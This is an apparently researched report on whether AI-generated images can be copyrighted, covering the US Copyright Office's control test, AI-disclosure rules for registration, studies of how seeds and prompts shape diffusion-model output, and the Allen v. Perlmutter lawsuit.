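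Daniel Gervais, another law professor, gave the Office an example much like the shell on the beach: someone who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, does not become its author. Unlike the gallery visitor, though, a prompter has some influence on how the elephant looks. The report's wording allows for this difference, since it says only that adoption does not "in itself" make someone an author.

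Other commenters pointed to art that depends on chance. Jackson Pollock could not know exactly where the paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a stationary camera does not decide when a bear walks past. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and the placement of each addition, and applied the paint with his own movements. It also noted that the photographer chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure.

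The Office concluded that the issue is how much control the person had, and that the result need not be predictable. It still relies heavily on the fact that outputs vary. The two positions are consistent because, according to the 2026 brief, randomness does not itself rule out copyright but is evidence of how much of the picture came from the system. The Office is therefore making a judgement of degree, and there is no obvious point at which a user has enough control.

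### A finding with a date on it

The Office repeatedly limits its conclusion about prompts to the technology of the time. It says a different conclusion might be right if AI systems one day give users so much control that the system's part becomes "rote or mechanical". But if systems get better at rewriting and improving prompts automatically, users may have less control.

The report is firmer about prompts in some places than in others. The executive summary says that prompts "do not alone provide sufficient control", while the conclusion says that prompts alone are "unlikely" to be enough at this stage. The report also says that copyright in AI output needs case-by-case analysis, which fits better with "unlikely" than with a flat rule. The Motion Picture Association had warned the Office against saying that prompts could never be enough, because prompts were likely to become much more detailed.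 The Office avoided saying never, but an applicant with a long, precise prompt today still has to overcome a general finding about systems available in January 2025.

### Putting your own work in, or adding it afterwards

The Office is much more willing to recognise authorship when a person gives the AI something they made, which the report calls an expressive input. An illustrator might upload a drawing and ask the system to recolour it, or an author might upload a first-person story and ask for a third-person version. If the person's own copyrightable work is perceptible in the output, they are the author of at least that portion. In one work the Office registered, the outline of a hand-drawn mask and the arrangement of its rosebuds were plainly visible in the AI's realistic version.

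The protection works much like the copyright in a derivative work. It covers the human expression that people can perceive in the output, and possibly the arrangement of the human and AI elements, but not the AI elements on their own.

If the test for a drawing is whether the person's expression is visible in the output, it is not obvious why the same test should not apply to a prompt. Gervais thought that in exceptional cases a detailed prompt could contain creative choices that are "directly perceptible in the machine's output". The Office refuses to apply the test to prompts because a prompt does not control how the system interprets it. But a person who supplies a drawing does not control that either, and gets protection only for the expression that remains visible in the output. A better defence of the Office's position is that a drawing already fixes particular lines and shapes, which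 can be compared with the output one by one, while even a precise description of a face fits many faces. That is a strong reason to expect few prompts to qualify, though it does not show that none can.

Under both the guidance and the report, a person can also own the copyright in creative modifications to AI output, or in a creative selection and arrangement of it. The Office generally refuses to protect an arrangement of only two or three elements. A film with AI-generated backgrounds or special effects is still copyrightable as a whole, even though the backgrounds and effects are not copyrightable separately.

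Inpainting means regenerating a chosen region of an image while leaving the rest unchanged. In Midjourney, the user draws around part of a picture and enters a new prompt for that part. The Office says that such tools, "unlike prompts alone", can let the user control the selection and placement of individual elements, so the results may be copyrightable. Because a prompt still fills each region, however, the user gains control over where things go but not over what appears there. The natural reading is that a person who inpaints enough can own the composition without owning the stream, the tree or the face that the system put in each place.

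### How to register a work that contains AI material

The Copyright Act lets the Register ask for any information that bears on the existence, ownership or duration of a copyright, and the Office uses that power to require applicants to disclose their use of AI.

1. The applicant fills in the Standard Application and names the human author, as ArentFox Schiff's *US Copyright Office Issues Registration Guidelines for Works with Material Created Using* explains.
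2. The applicant works out whether the work contains more than a de minimis amount of AI-generated material, meaning more than an amount too small to matter.
3. If it does, the applicant briefly describes what the human author contributed, such as "text" or "new artwork".
4. In the part of the form headed "limitation of claim", the applicant excludes the AI-generated material. This statement is the disclaimer.
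5. An examiner reviews the claim and may ask questions, including what the AI produced and what the person changed afterwards. The examiner can also offer to register the work if the applicant narrows the claim.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Facts at a Glance* gives a processing time of two and a half months for registrations in the 2025 fiscal year.

The threshold in the second step is not numerical. The Office's manual for examiners, the *Compendium of U.S. Copyright Office Practices*, also uses the word "appreciable", and it lists facts, ideas and direct quotations as things nobody needs to disclaim. A generated picture that makes up most of the finished work is well over the threshold. The Office has conceded that closer cases may arise in future, and an artist who has replaced a few small objects in a large painting has little guidance.

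The disclaimer can be very short. The applicant with the hand-drawn mask excluded "any non-human expression". The author of a children's book with AI-generated pictures might claim the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, and exclude "artwork generated by AI". The Copyright Office says it does not want a detailed list of tools or the exact proportion of the work each produced.

The same requirement applies to works made without AI. A publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to an old novel must exclude the novel from the claim, and a musician who samples a track must exclude the sample. Application forms from as early as 1909 had a space for the "New Matter in This Version". The Office's best answer to the complaint that it penalises people for using AI is that it applies the same rule to other works. But this answer assumes that the applicant did not author the generated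 material, which some applicants dispute.

The certificate then covers the human contribution and gives the owner no rights in the excluded material. It serves as evidence for that contribution and for the facts stated in the certificate. The Office sometimes adds a note, as it did for the mask, where it limited the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible in the deposit" (the copy submitted with the application). The note does not identify which lines are protected, so a court will have to decide that if someone copies the picture.

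The system depends on honesty because applicants are responsible for disclosing AI content, as Copyright Alliance's *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work* stresses. Allen's original application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because his picture had been in the national news. Most applicants' work doesn't get that kind of attention, so an applicant who doesn't disclose AI content may get a broader certificate than one who does.

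A court may still invalidate the broader certificate. The Act allows a challenge to a registration based on information the applicant knew was inaccurate, and in 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated one because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's work. ArentFox Schiff notes that, under the guidance, people who applied before March 2023 should also check their filings and correct any that did not properly disclose AI material.

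### How many works have qualified

By January 2025 the Office had registered "hundreds" of works that incorporate AI-generated material. A year later, its *Allen* brief put the number of registrations for works created using AI in the "thousands". *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported a figure of more than 6,000 from Shira Perlmutter, the Register, on 21 April. By a Senate hearing in May, the number had passed 7,000, according to Holland & Knight (2026) and IPWatchdog's *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence as AI and Executive Overreach Dominate Oversight* (2026).

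Those numbers show that works made with AI can be registered, contrary to a common belief. They are still small compared with the 415,780 registrations of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year. If the "hundreds" of January 2025 had become 7,000 by May 2026, the Office registered at least 6,000 such works in about sixteen months, or roughly one in ninety registrations at the 2025 rate. The share of new works containing AI material is probably higher, because the count includes only works whose applicants disclosed it.

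The totals don't show whether prompting is authorship. Holland & Knight describe the 7,000 as claims in which the applicant disclaimed the AI material, so each registration is based on something else, such as text a person wrote or an arrangement they made. The totals also don't show how many applicants the Office turned down or how many gave up.

### Is the control test new, and should Congress replace it?

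Allen accuses the Office of inventing a standard by turning "musings" from 1965 into a legal requirement. The Office answers that Kaminstein only restated the established rule in plain terms, and that the definitions of an author in the Wilde photograph case and in *Reid* lead to the same result. The Office is right that control has long mattered, as it did for Sarony. But neither definition uses the word "control," and neither case had to decide how much of it an author needs. The Office has turned a consideration from the old cases into the main test, which is reasonable but goes further than restating them.

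Other critics accept the test but dislike its effects. Microsoft and GitHub told the U.S. Copyright Office that uncertainty about ownership makes work created with AI tools less commercially viable. The Office replied that courts will provide more guidance, and that a new statute could not be much clearer because so much depends on how each work was made. The Office is probably right, but its answer doesn't give much help to a games studio that has to decide this month whether to use generated artwork.

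Some commenters said stronger protection would help people with disabilities create. The Office pointed out that their examples, such as text-to-speech, used AI as a tool, which its rules already allow. It had recently registered a recording in which AI converted another singer's performance into the voice of the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech is limited after a stroke.

Others wanted AI output to be protected by copyright, or by a separate right designed for it, to encourage people to produce more. The Office rejected both proposals. AI developers already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their software, and the technology spread quickly without assurance that anyone could own its output. Hugging Face, an AI company, said that the hope of copyright in model output drives very little innovation in the field.

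The Office also feared that large amounts of generated work would make it harder for human authors to earn a living. Universal Music Group had told it that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks were threatening to dilute musicians' royalties. But those tracks appeared while their copyright status was doubtful at best, so withholding copyright evidently does not stop people from producing them in large numbers. It may still make generated music less profitable, since competitors can copy an unprotected track, but the report does not measure that effect.

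### The position in 2026

In its Part 2 report, the Office promised more registration guidance and an update to the *Compendium*. In January 2026 its lawyers were still citing the 2021 edition. According to Holland & Knight, Perlmutter told senators in May that copyright requires a human author and that human selection, coordination and arrangement can qualify for protection. The report gives the same account of the law.

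For more than a year, it was uncertain whether Perlmutter would remain in charge of that policy. The White House dismissed her in May 2025, she sued, and the D.C. Circuit allowed her to stay in the post during the case. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 June the Supreme Court denied the administration's request to suspend the order protecting her. A different Register could revise the guidance without a change in the Copyright Act, because the finding about prompts is the Office's own reading of the law and the technology.

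## How far do prompts control what a generator produces?

The Copyright Office's conclusion about prompts rests partly on the factual claim that someone who types a prompt does not determine what the picture looks like. Computer scientists have tested parts of this claim, mostly to learn why generators leave out things people ask for. Their results support the claim fairly well for short prompts and for the older systems in the Office's examples, but less well when a person uses the layout and editing tools that have appeared since.

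### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Midjourney and many other image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a very large number of captioned pictures, add random speckle, called noise, to each, and adjust the model until it can estimate the noise they added. To generate a picture, the software starts with only noise, which the Copyright Office compared to television static in its 2023 letter about the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* (quoted by the law firm Finnegan, 2023). The model estimates the noise and the software removes some of it, repeating this perhaps forty times until a clean picture remains. The result looks like the same general kind of picture as those used in training because the model's estimates reflect patterns in them, not a particular picture hidden in the starting noise.

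The prompt affects every round. The model makes one estimate without the prompt and another with it, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The number w sets how strongly the prompt affects the picture. A higher w usually makes the picture match the prompt more closely, but this depends on the starting noise. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some starting noises produce pictures that match the prompt even when w is low, while others produce pictures that stray from it even when w is high.

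The seed determines the starting noise. Midjourney's help page *Seeds* says that users can enter any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and that the system otherwise picks a new one at random each time. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* explains that programs need a random seed because computers are deterministic and cannot produce true randomness. The same prompt usually starts from different noise, so it gives different pictures. Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, but they also make random choices, so their results vary too.

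### What depends on the noise and what depends on the words

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested the effect of seeds by running 22,512 prompts through two versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, with the same 1,024 seeds for every prompt, producing about 46 million pictures. The position, size and apparent depth of a given kind of object, such as a horse or a bowl, depended largely on the seed and stayed about the same when the researchers changed an adjective in the prompt. Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures, or pictures with a border, whatever the prompt.

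The researchers also trained a program to identify which of the 1,024 seeds was used for a picture, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence against prompters' control than it sounds, because the program may have used traces that no viewer would notice. The researchers could not tell what it was relying on.

Other studies support this. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) says that the starting noise strongly influences colour palettes and poses, regardless of what the prompt means. The picture's subject depends much more on the words. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports that changing the seed could alter the layout but had little effect on the content, and that average scores over more than a thousand prompts barely changed. But averages can hide individual failures. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based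 Seed Selection* (2026) notes that a bad seed can cause the model to leave out an object the user asked for.

So with a text prompt alone, the words mostly supply the subject, while the noise strongly influences position, pose and colour. This is a problem for prompters who claim authorship, because pose and arrangement are among the choices that made Sarony the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde. The division may be less sharp in Midjourney, which tells users that seeds have "the least impact on the final image" compared with the prompt, the model version and the settings. Its help page gives no measurements, but the studies of seeds tested other systems, so their results may not apply to Midjourney.

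### Repeating a picture and controlling it

Reusing a seed makes a picture repeatable. Midjourney puts the match at 99 percent in version 8.1, though it warns that a seed may stop working as expected after a break. But a seed doesn't give the user control over the picture, because nobody can tell from the number 48,213 whether the horse will be on the left until they see the result. Similarly, someone who writes down the page number of a picture in a library book can find it again without having had any part in drawing it.

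Seeds can still help a user gain control. Midjourney recommends fixing the seed when testing a prompt, which lets the user change one thing at a time. If the user changes "noon" to "dusk" and the horse stays roughly where it was, the new word very likely changed the light. Fixing the seed stops the dice from rolling in the Copyright Office's comparison, but the user still didn't choose where the horse stands.

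### The examples in the Copyright Office's record

The Office wrote in its *Zarya* letter that a prompt may influence a picture but "does not dictate a specific result" (quoted in Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn*, 2023). Its 2026 brief in *Allen* supports this with twelve pictures that Midjourney produced from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a green ceramic glaze). Each shows a green owl-shaped pitcher, but the shape, shade of green and eye colour vary.

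A second prompt was "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy". Midjourney produced four bunnies, but the U.S. Copyright Office points out that several have upright ears, one has only a single ear, and not all seem happy. A third, longer prompt described a hologram of an elderly, curly-haired woman named Raya inside a Star Trek spaceship. The resulting picture shows a woman who isn't elderly, a generic science fiction setting, and a large viewscreen that the prompt did not clearly specify.

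As an example for its 2025 report, the Office's staff used Google's Gemini to generate an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini produced the cat as requested, but not the "highly detailed wood environment." Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the system added, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, clothes under the robe, and an incongruous human hand.

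These pictures show two problems. The bunny's high ears and the missing wood are failures to follow instructions, which a better generator might avoid. The prompts did not specify the owl's eyes or the cat's breed, so any generator would have to fill in those details. Better technology reduces the first problem much more than the second, because no written description covers everything visible in a picture.

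The brief also quotes Midjourney's advice to users. The company told them to use short, simple sentences and avoid long lists, and warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. It also said that anything the user left out would be "randomized". Because they come from the company itself, these instructions are good evidence of how Midjourney worked around the time of Allen's application, but the product has changed since.

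The examples are also rather easy cases for the Office, since nobody would expect three words to determine what a pitcher looks like. The owls show that a short prompt leaves nearly everything open, but not how much a three-hundred-word prompt would leave open.

### How much does picking one image add?

Prompters also choose among the results. Jason Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time, so he had at least 2,496 candidates. Information theory measures a choice in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 2,496 equally likely candidates conveys log2(2,496), or about 11.3 bits, so about a dozen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the picture he picked.

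That is very little information for a picture. Selecting the final image conveys about as much as pointing to one square in a 50-by-50 grid laid over it, which is roughly enough to place one small object. It also conveys about as much as choosing one word from a list of 2,500. Doubling the number of prompts to 1,248 would add only one bit. A prompt of a few dozen words carries far more information than the final selection, so a prompter who wants to show control has a better argument from what they wrote than from how many pictures they looked through.

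This arithmetic is an illustration, and no court uses it as a legal test. It leaves out anything Allen learned from the early pictures and used in later prompts. It also leaves out Midjourney's "variations" step, in which he chose a picture and received four more like it. Each further choice among four could add up to two bits. Bits also don't measure creativity, only the size of a choice, and a photographer deciding when to press the shutter may make a creative choice among only a few moments.

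### Can people get the picture they have in mind?

One good way to test how much prompts control the output is to give people a target picture and see how close they can get to it. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, asked 50 professional artists and 49 other people to copy pictures using a version of Stable Diffusion. Each person had two minutes to write a prompt of up to thirty words, then chose the best of four results. A program scored how similar the results were to the target, with 1 meaning identical.

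The artists' pictures scored about 0.03 higher on average. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the artists' greater experience with AI did not account for it. Some of an artist's skill in looking at pictures therefore affects the output through the prompt, so the result is not purely a matter of chance. The artists were no better at picking the best of the four results, but those results were so similar by the researchers' measure that there was little room for skill in choosing.

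The experiment's design also shows that a prompt only partly determines the output. The targets came from the same generator that participants used, but with different seeds, so participants could not have reproduced a target even with its exact prompt.

In a larger experiment, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, had 1,893 people try to reproduce a photograph or design in at least ten attempts. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3. The DALL-E 3 users got closer to the target and wrote prompts 24 percent longer. To find out why they did better, the researchers ran the prompts written for each model through the other. About half of the improvement came from the model and about half from the way people changed their prompts to suit it.

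The prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no measurable benefit on DALL-E 2. Extra detail in a prompt helps only if the model can act on it, so a finding about how much control prompts give can go out of date with the next model. The improvement was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment shows that people can steer a generator, but not that they determine the result.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its usual setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites the user's prompts. The rewriting cut the newer model's advantage by 58 percent. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which is a serious problem for someone trying to copy a particular picture but may not bother someone who just wants an attractive one. *PromptPaint* (2023) reports a similar pattern in which people trying an experimental image tool tended to be more dissatisfied with randomness when they had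 a concrete picture in mind. One of them compared using the tool to being Steve Jobs, with the AI as an Apple employee, which is similar to the Copyright Office's comparison with a client and an artist.

In *Prompt and Circumstances*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2026) showed generated pictures to 230 people and asked them to guess the prompts. They generated 50 pictures from each guess and compared them with 200 from the original prompt. A guess counted as a match if a statistical test could not tell the two sets apart. On the measures the researchers trusted, between 7 and 23 percent of guesses matched. People often identified the subject but had trouble guessing the style words, such as those for lighting or medium.

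This result slightly supports both sides. Most guesses at the prompt failed to reproduce some effects of the original wording, so the choice of words evidently mattered. But if viewers can rarely recover that wording, it is harder to argue that a prompter's choices are perceptible in the output. One could still argue it, because a viewer may see that the light is soft and golden without knowing which phrase produced it.

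### Following longer instructions

Developers now test generators on prompts far longer than Midjourney once advised. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) gives each instruction in a short and a long version with the same meaning, to see whether length causes problems. *TIT-Score* (2025) introduces 200 prompts of at least 250 words each and records which of the resulting pictures people preferred. *Draw ALL Your Imagine* (2025) describes a test that grades nine aspects of a picture separately, including lighting, composition and pose. AI models usually do the grading, as they do in all three tests that *i1* (2026) uses to evaluate its own image generator.

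Such tests can show whether a model still ignores requests like "low ears", but they are much less useful for measuring control, because they grade a picture against what the prompt asked for. All twelve owl pitchers would get full marks, since each is a pitcher, an owl and green. A generator could score 100 percent on every such test and still supply most of what makes one picture different from another.

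A long prompt leaves fewer gaps for the generator to fill. To find out how many remain, researchers could generate a hundred pictures from the same 250-word prompt and measure how much they differ in features such as pose and composition. If they differed only in small ways, the Office's argument based on varying outputs would be much weaker for that prompt.

### Tools that leave less to chance

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the system Allen used only let him accept a whole image or reject it and try again. Models that edit images from plain-English instructions, which the Office's brief treats as outside the case, give the user more control. If a bunny comes out with high ears, the user can ask for lower ones. The system still draws the new ears, but the user has chosen one more feature of the image and can then change the floor and the light.

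With inpainting, chance still affects what appears inside the region the user marks. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* reports that when inpainting was used to remove objects from photographs, some random seeds tended to put stray lettering in the empty space.

Layout control lets the user specify where each person or object goes. *EliGen* (2025) describes a system in which objects stayed in their assigned places when the seed changed, though their details varied. This suggests testing what a user controlled by keeping the input the same, changing the seed, and seeing which features remain. Some of those features will be mere ideas, such as the owl shape of the pitchers, and others will be features the model produces whatever the user enters. It therefore also helps to keep the seed the same and see what changes with the input.

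Other tools take pictures as instructions. ControlNet, an addition to diffusion models, makes the output follow a sketch, an outline or a stick-figure pose. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) shows images in several styles made from the same pose and prompt. Midjourney recommends style references, pictures whose look the output should share, and "omni references", pictures of a person or object to include.

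| Feature of the picture | What it mostly depends on with a text prompt alone | Tool that gives the user more say |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The prompt | Plain-language editing |
| Position and size of objects | The starting noise | Layout control |
| Pose | The starting noise, unless the prompt describes it well | A sketch or stick figure |
| Colours and style | The prompt in general terms, the noise and the model for the rest | A style reference |
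| Fine details, such as the folds in a sleeve | The noise and the model | The user's own drawing or photograph, or repainting by hand |

More control over the output does not always mean more authorship. The Copyright Office already accepts a user's own expressive input, such as a sketch, as a basis for protection. Using a stranger's photograph as a reference may give the user just as much control, but the expression that carries over belongs to the stranger.

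*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a tool that shows users the gaps in their prompts before it generates anything. The tool draws a diagram of the planned scene, with solid borders around details the user mentioned and dashed borders around details the system has added. For a party of cats, it might add a table or, on its boldest setting, a disco ball. It also shows questions with three to five suggested answers and a button marked "You Decide". For video, it also lists camera motion, pacing and duration, which the system would otherwise set without the user's input.

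Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried the tool and rated its effect on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. On average, they rated its effect on their sense of control at 3.89, but its effect on their sense of authorship, meaning their willingness to take public credit for the work, at 2.75. With so few people and no comparison group, these numbers are only suggestive, and opinions on authorship varied widely. One participant who felt no ownership of the result said the tool had offered options to choose between at every step, and by the end it was hard to say whether this was the picture they had originally wanted.

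## Can hundreds of prompts make someone an author? The case of Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, says he knew what picture he wanted before he began prompting. In 2022 he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, edited the result, and won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with the picture, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial". The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. Munck Wilson reports that Edward Lee, a law professor supporting Allen, told the Colorado court it was the first federal court to review the Office's authorship test for a picture made by prompting.

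*Allen v. Perlmutter* is the best chance so far for a judge to decide whether writing prompts can make someone an author. But it is a poor test case, because Allen would not show the Copyright Office his prompts or exclude any part of the picture from his claim. The judge has little evidence of what Allen wrote and could rule against him without deciding much about prompting.

### How Allen made the picture

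In *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) says he imagined women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera before an audience in a grand theatre with a large circular window. He typed a prompt and waited about a minute for four images. Then he worked out which instructions Midjourney had followed, reworded or deleted some, and emphasized those it had missed. He estimates that repeating this process took 114.4 hours, allowing one minute to generate each batch and ten minutes to review it.

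Allen compares himself to a film director working with a camera operator, and points out that the record for retakes of a scene with dialogue is only 148. The comparison may not help him, because if a camera operator got the shot wrong 623 times, most people would conclude that the director had very little control over the camera. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly argues that Allen had to keep trying because his prompts did not determine what Midjourney produced.

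Allen picked one image, asked Midjourney for variations on it, and accepted one of those. His lawyer told the U.S. Copyright Office that he found this image attractive and "similar to what he intended to create". He enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and "beautify" details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. In the complaint, he says he also added elements in Photoshop. The Office's brief shows the image before and after these edits side by side and describes the subjects, poses, composition and lighting as nearly identical.

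### The prompts he would not show

Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022, naming himself as the sole author. When the examiner learned that he had used Midjourney and asked for the prompts, Allen supplied only a general description. He said the prompts covered the subject, type of scene, genre, tone, colours, composition, style or era, and how lifelike the picture should be.

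Allen gives four reasons for keeping the prompts to himself. The Office had not said what kind of prompt would be sufficient, so an examiner could use their number or complexity as an excuse to refuse him. The Office would probably dismiss them as ideas. Showing them would be like explaining a magic trick, which makes it "far less impressive". Finally, painters do not have to send in a video of themselves painting.

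The point about painters is partly fair, because the Office normally takes an applicant's word about who made a work. But Allen was asking the Office to accept that his prompts had determined a picture, and nobody can check that without seeing the prompts. The comparison with a magic trick hurts his case more, because if the prompts look unimpressive beside the picture, that is likely because much of the picture came from somewhere else.

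The examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" after Midjourney produced the image, and offered to consider registering that part if he excluded the rest. Allen declined, and the Office refused his application on 13 December 2022, writing that he "did not paint, sketch, color, or otherwise fix" any of the picture. He asked it to reconsider in January 2023 and again that July. The Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023 because a substantial part of the finished picture was still the Midjourney image, which Allen had not authored and would not disclaim. The Board did not rely on his use of Gigapixel AI.

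Allen had a practical reason to insist on registering the whole picture. He accuses an Australian artist of copying all of it into another work, and quotes the artist as writing online that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred". Allen also found a reproduction for sale on Etsy. A certificate covering only the Photoshop work might have helped against someone who copied the finished picture, edits included, but not against someone who copied only the women, the theatre and the window.

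### From complaint to final briefs

Allen sued on 26 September 2024. He wanted discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and opposed the government's request to move the case to the court's docket for reviewing agency decisions. Judge S. Kato Crews moved it in January 2025, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Two months later another judge sent the case on to be assigned for a decision on the merits, because the discovery dispute was too closely tied to the main question.

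In April 2025, Allen's lawyer asked to withdraw from the case because Allen had not paid all of her bills, and the court refused. Within days Allen had hired the lawyer who represents Stephen Thaler, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The case is now before Judge William J. Martinez.

On 25 August 2025, Allen moved for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Lee's brief followed on 3 September. The case paused during that autumn's government shutdown, and the Copyright Office answered on 16 January 2026 with its own request for summary judgment. Allen opposed that request and defended his motion in a reply dated 27 February by the Artificial Inventor Project, a site run by the team behind Thaler's case. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, but none had surfaced by early December.

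### Is the picture original enough?

Allen's motion begins with the two requirements for copyright, originality and fixation. Nobody disputes that an image file is fixed, so he concludes that the Office must have found the picture unoriginal. That finding would be hard to defend under the very low standard in *Feist*. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his argument that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it "literally won a state art competition".

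This argument doesn't address the U.S. Copyright Office's reason for refusing registration, which is that someone or something other than Allen created most of what the judges at the fair saw. Allen's prize is some evidence that the picture is creative, but the Office says it never found the picture insufficiently creative and does not judge artistic merit at all.

A narrower version of the argument does address the dispute. Allen argues in his motion that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions, and a court could find that those decisions meet the *Feist* standard even if Midjourney supplied the rest. That might make him the author of part of the picture, but he would still have to disclaim the rest.

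### Is Midjourney like a camera?

Both sides accept that a person can be an author while using a machine, and that the author does not have to make the picture physically. They disagree about how much of this picture came from Allen's choices.

Allen says that courts have never denied a photographer copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the specific result. That is probably close to right about photography cases, but the U.S. Copyright Office replies that control still affects how much of a photograph the copyright covers. Besides the case about the father and daughter outside the church, it cites *Mannion v. Coors Brewing* (2005), in which a New York court said that the photographer could not claim originality in his subject's "face, torso, and hands".

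The Office says that nothing in Allen's description of his prompts resembles what Sarony did when he posed Oscar Wilde and arranged the costume and draperies. The comparison is demanding, since an ordinary snapshot gets copyright with far less preparation. But Allen described his prompts to the examiner only in general terms, which makes it hard for him to answer. For instance, he said that his prompts addressed composition, but not what composition he asked for. "Wide view of a theatre" and a list of where each woman stands are both instructions about composition, but only the list resembles posing a subject.

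In the complaint, Allen also compares Midjourney to a calculator, since nobody credits a theorem to the calculator a mathematician used. The comparison works against him because a calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, so the person who enters the sum determines the result, whereas a person who enters a prompt does not determine which of many possible pictures Midjourney will produce.

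### Can he claim the lucky parts?

In his motion, Allen called unintended and unforeseen results "a cornerstone of copyrightable works", IPWatchdog reports. He relies on the thunderclap passage in *Alfred Bell*, the case about engravings, to argue that an artist can adopt as his own even outcomes "entirely out of his control".

The Office says the court need not decide whether an author must intend every detail. Under its reading of *Alfred Bell*, people can claim accidental features of their own work, but cannot adopt expression that someone or something else produced. It argues that nearly everything in a Midjourney image comes from the starting noise and the model. Allen concedes part of this in his brief, writing that selecting a shell on a beach "may not make one the owner" of it.

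On this point the two sides answer each other, and the Office has the better argument. Allen needs adoption only for the details his prompts didn't determine, perhaps the folds of a dress or the faces in the audience. *Alfred Bell* would help him claim those details only if he was already making the picture, as the engraver was, and the court has to decide whether he was. Adoption might therefore extend Allen's claim, but only if he first establishes it on other grounds.

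He also cites the church photograph case for the idea that choosing the moment to take a picture can involve "complete chance". The U.S. Copyright Office points out that the court in that case expressly said it was not dealing with a photographer who caught an unusual moment by luck. The remark about chance comes from a footnote and gives Allen little support.

### Did the Office make up its test?

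Allen says that the Office invented its test and never defined the "traditional elements of authorship" the test refers to. Lee agrees that the refusal conflicts with the statute and with Supreme Court precedent, and adds that copyright law has always accommodated "new methods for people to create" and that the Office dismissed this.

Allen makes a more technical argument in the complaint, based on the Office's manual, which describes works whose traditional elements a machine "conceived and executed". He reads this as a two-part test, under which the Office can refuse to register a work only if the machine did both. He argues that he conceived the picture and that the Office therefore cannot refuse to register it.

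He is right about the word "and", which the Office has not handled consistently. But the sentence in the manual contrasts a work that is basically human with one in which the machine did everything. It doesn't mean that every case in between counts as human. If it did, anyone who imagined a picture and typed one word would be the author of the resulting image, because the machine had not conceived it.

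Allen argues that he passes the Office's test even if it is valid. The Review Board itself wrote that his prompts had covered genre, tone, colour, style and realism, and he asks how someone who decided all that could lack creative control. The Office answers that a requested style, such as Renaissance art, is an idea, while a particular picture in that style is expression. This is convincing on the description Allen gave, because two painters could make the same choices in every category on his list and produce pictures with almost nothing in common. Detailed instructions about each figure might have changed this conclusion, but the Office never saw any.

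Allen also accuses the Office of policing artists' methods. He cites *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), in which the Supreme Court said that whether a design can be copyrighted depends on how people perceive it, "not how or why" someone made it. But that case was about whether the decoration on cheerleading uniforms could have copyright separately from the clothes, and nobody doubted that people had designed it. Both sides are inconsistent about method. Allen says the process is irrelevant but relies on his 624 prompts. The Office quotes *Meshwerks* for the rule that courts look only at the final product, but its decision depends on how Midjourney works.

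His other complaints are weaker. He argues that the refusal denies him a constitutional right to own the picture, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to create copyrights rather than granting them to anyone directly. He also suspects the Office of punishing him for using AI after the controversy over his prize. That is hard to believe, because the examiner offered to consider registering his edits. Allen's complaint also says the Office granted copyright to an artist who generated images with AI and then painted them by hand. He reads this as a rule that AI art is acceptable only if the artist can repaint it. A simpler explanation is that the Office granted copyright because the hand-painted versions contained her own brushwork.

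### What do 624 prompts prove?

The Office treats Allen's count of his prompts as a claim to copyright based on effort, which *Feist* rules out. Allen says that the Office misunderstands him and that the prompts are "a testament not purely to effort, but to intentionality", meaning they show he was working towards a particular picture.

That is a better argument, and *Feist* doesn't refute it. Effort doesn't create copyright, but a record of what someone did can still be evidence of what they intended. Allen also says that if Midjourney had been trained on different pictures and produced different outputs, he would have kept revising until he got what he wanted. This claim deserves more attention than the Office's brief gives it. Someone who would have reached the same picture by another route has a good claim to have determined it, even if each step was unpredictable.

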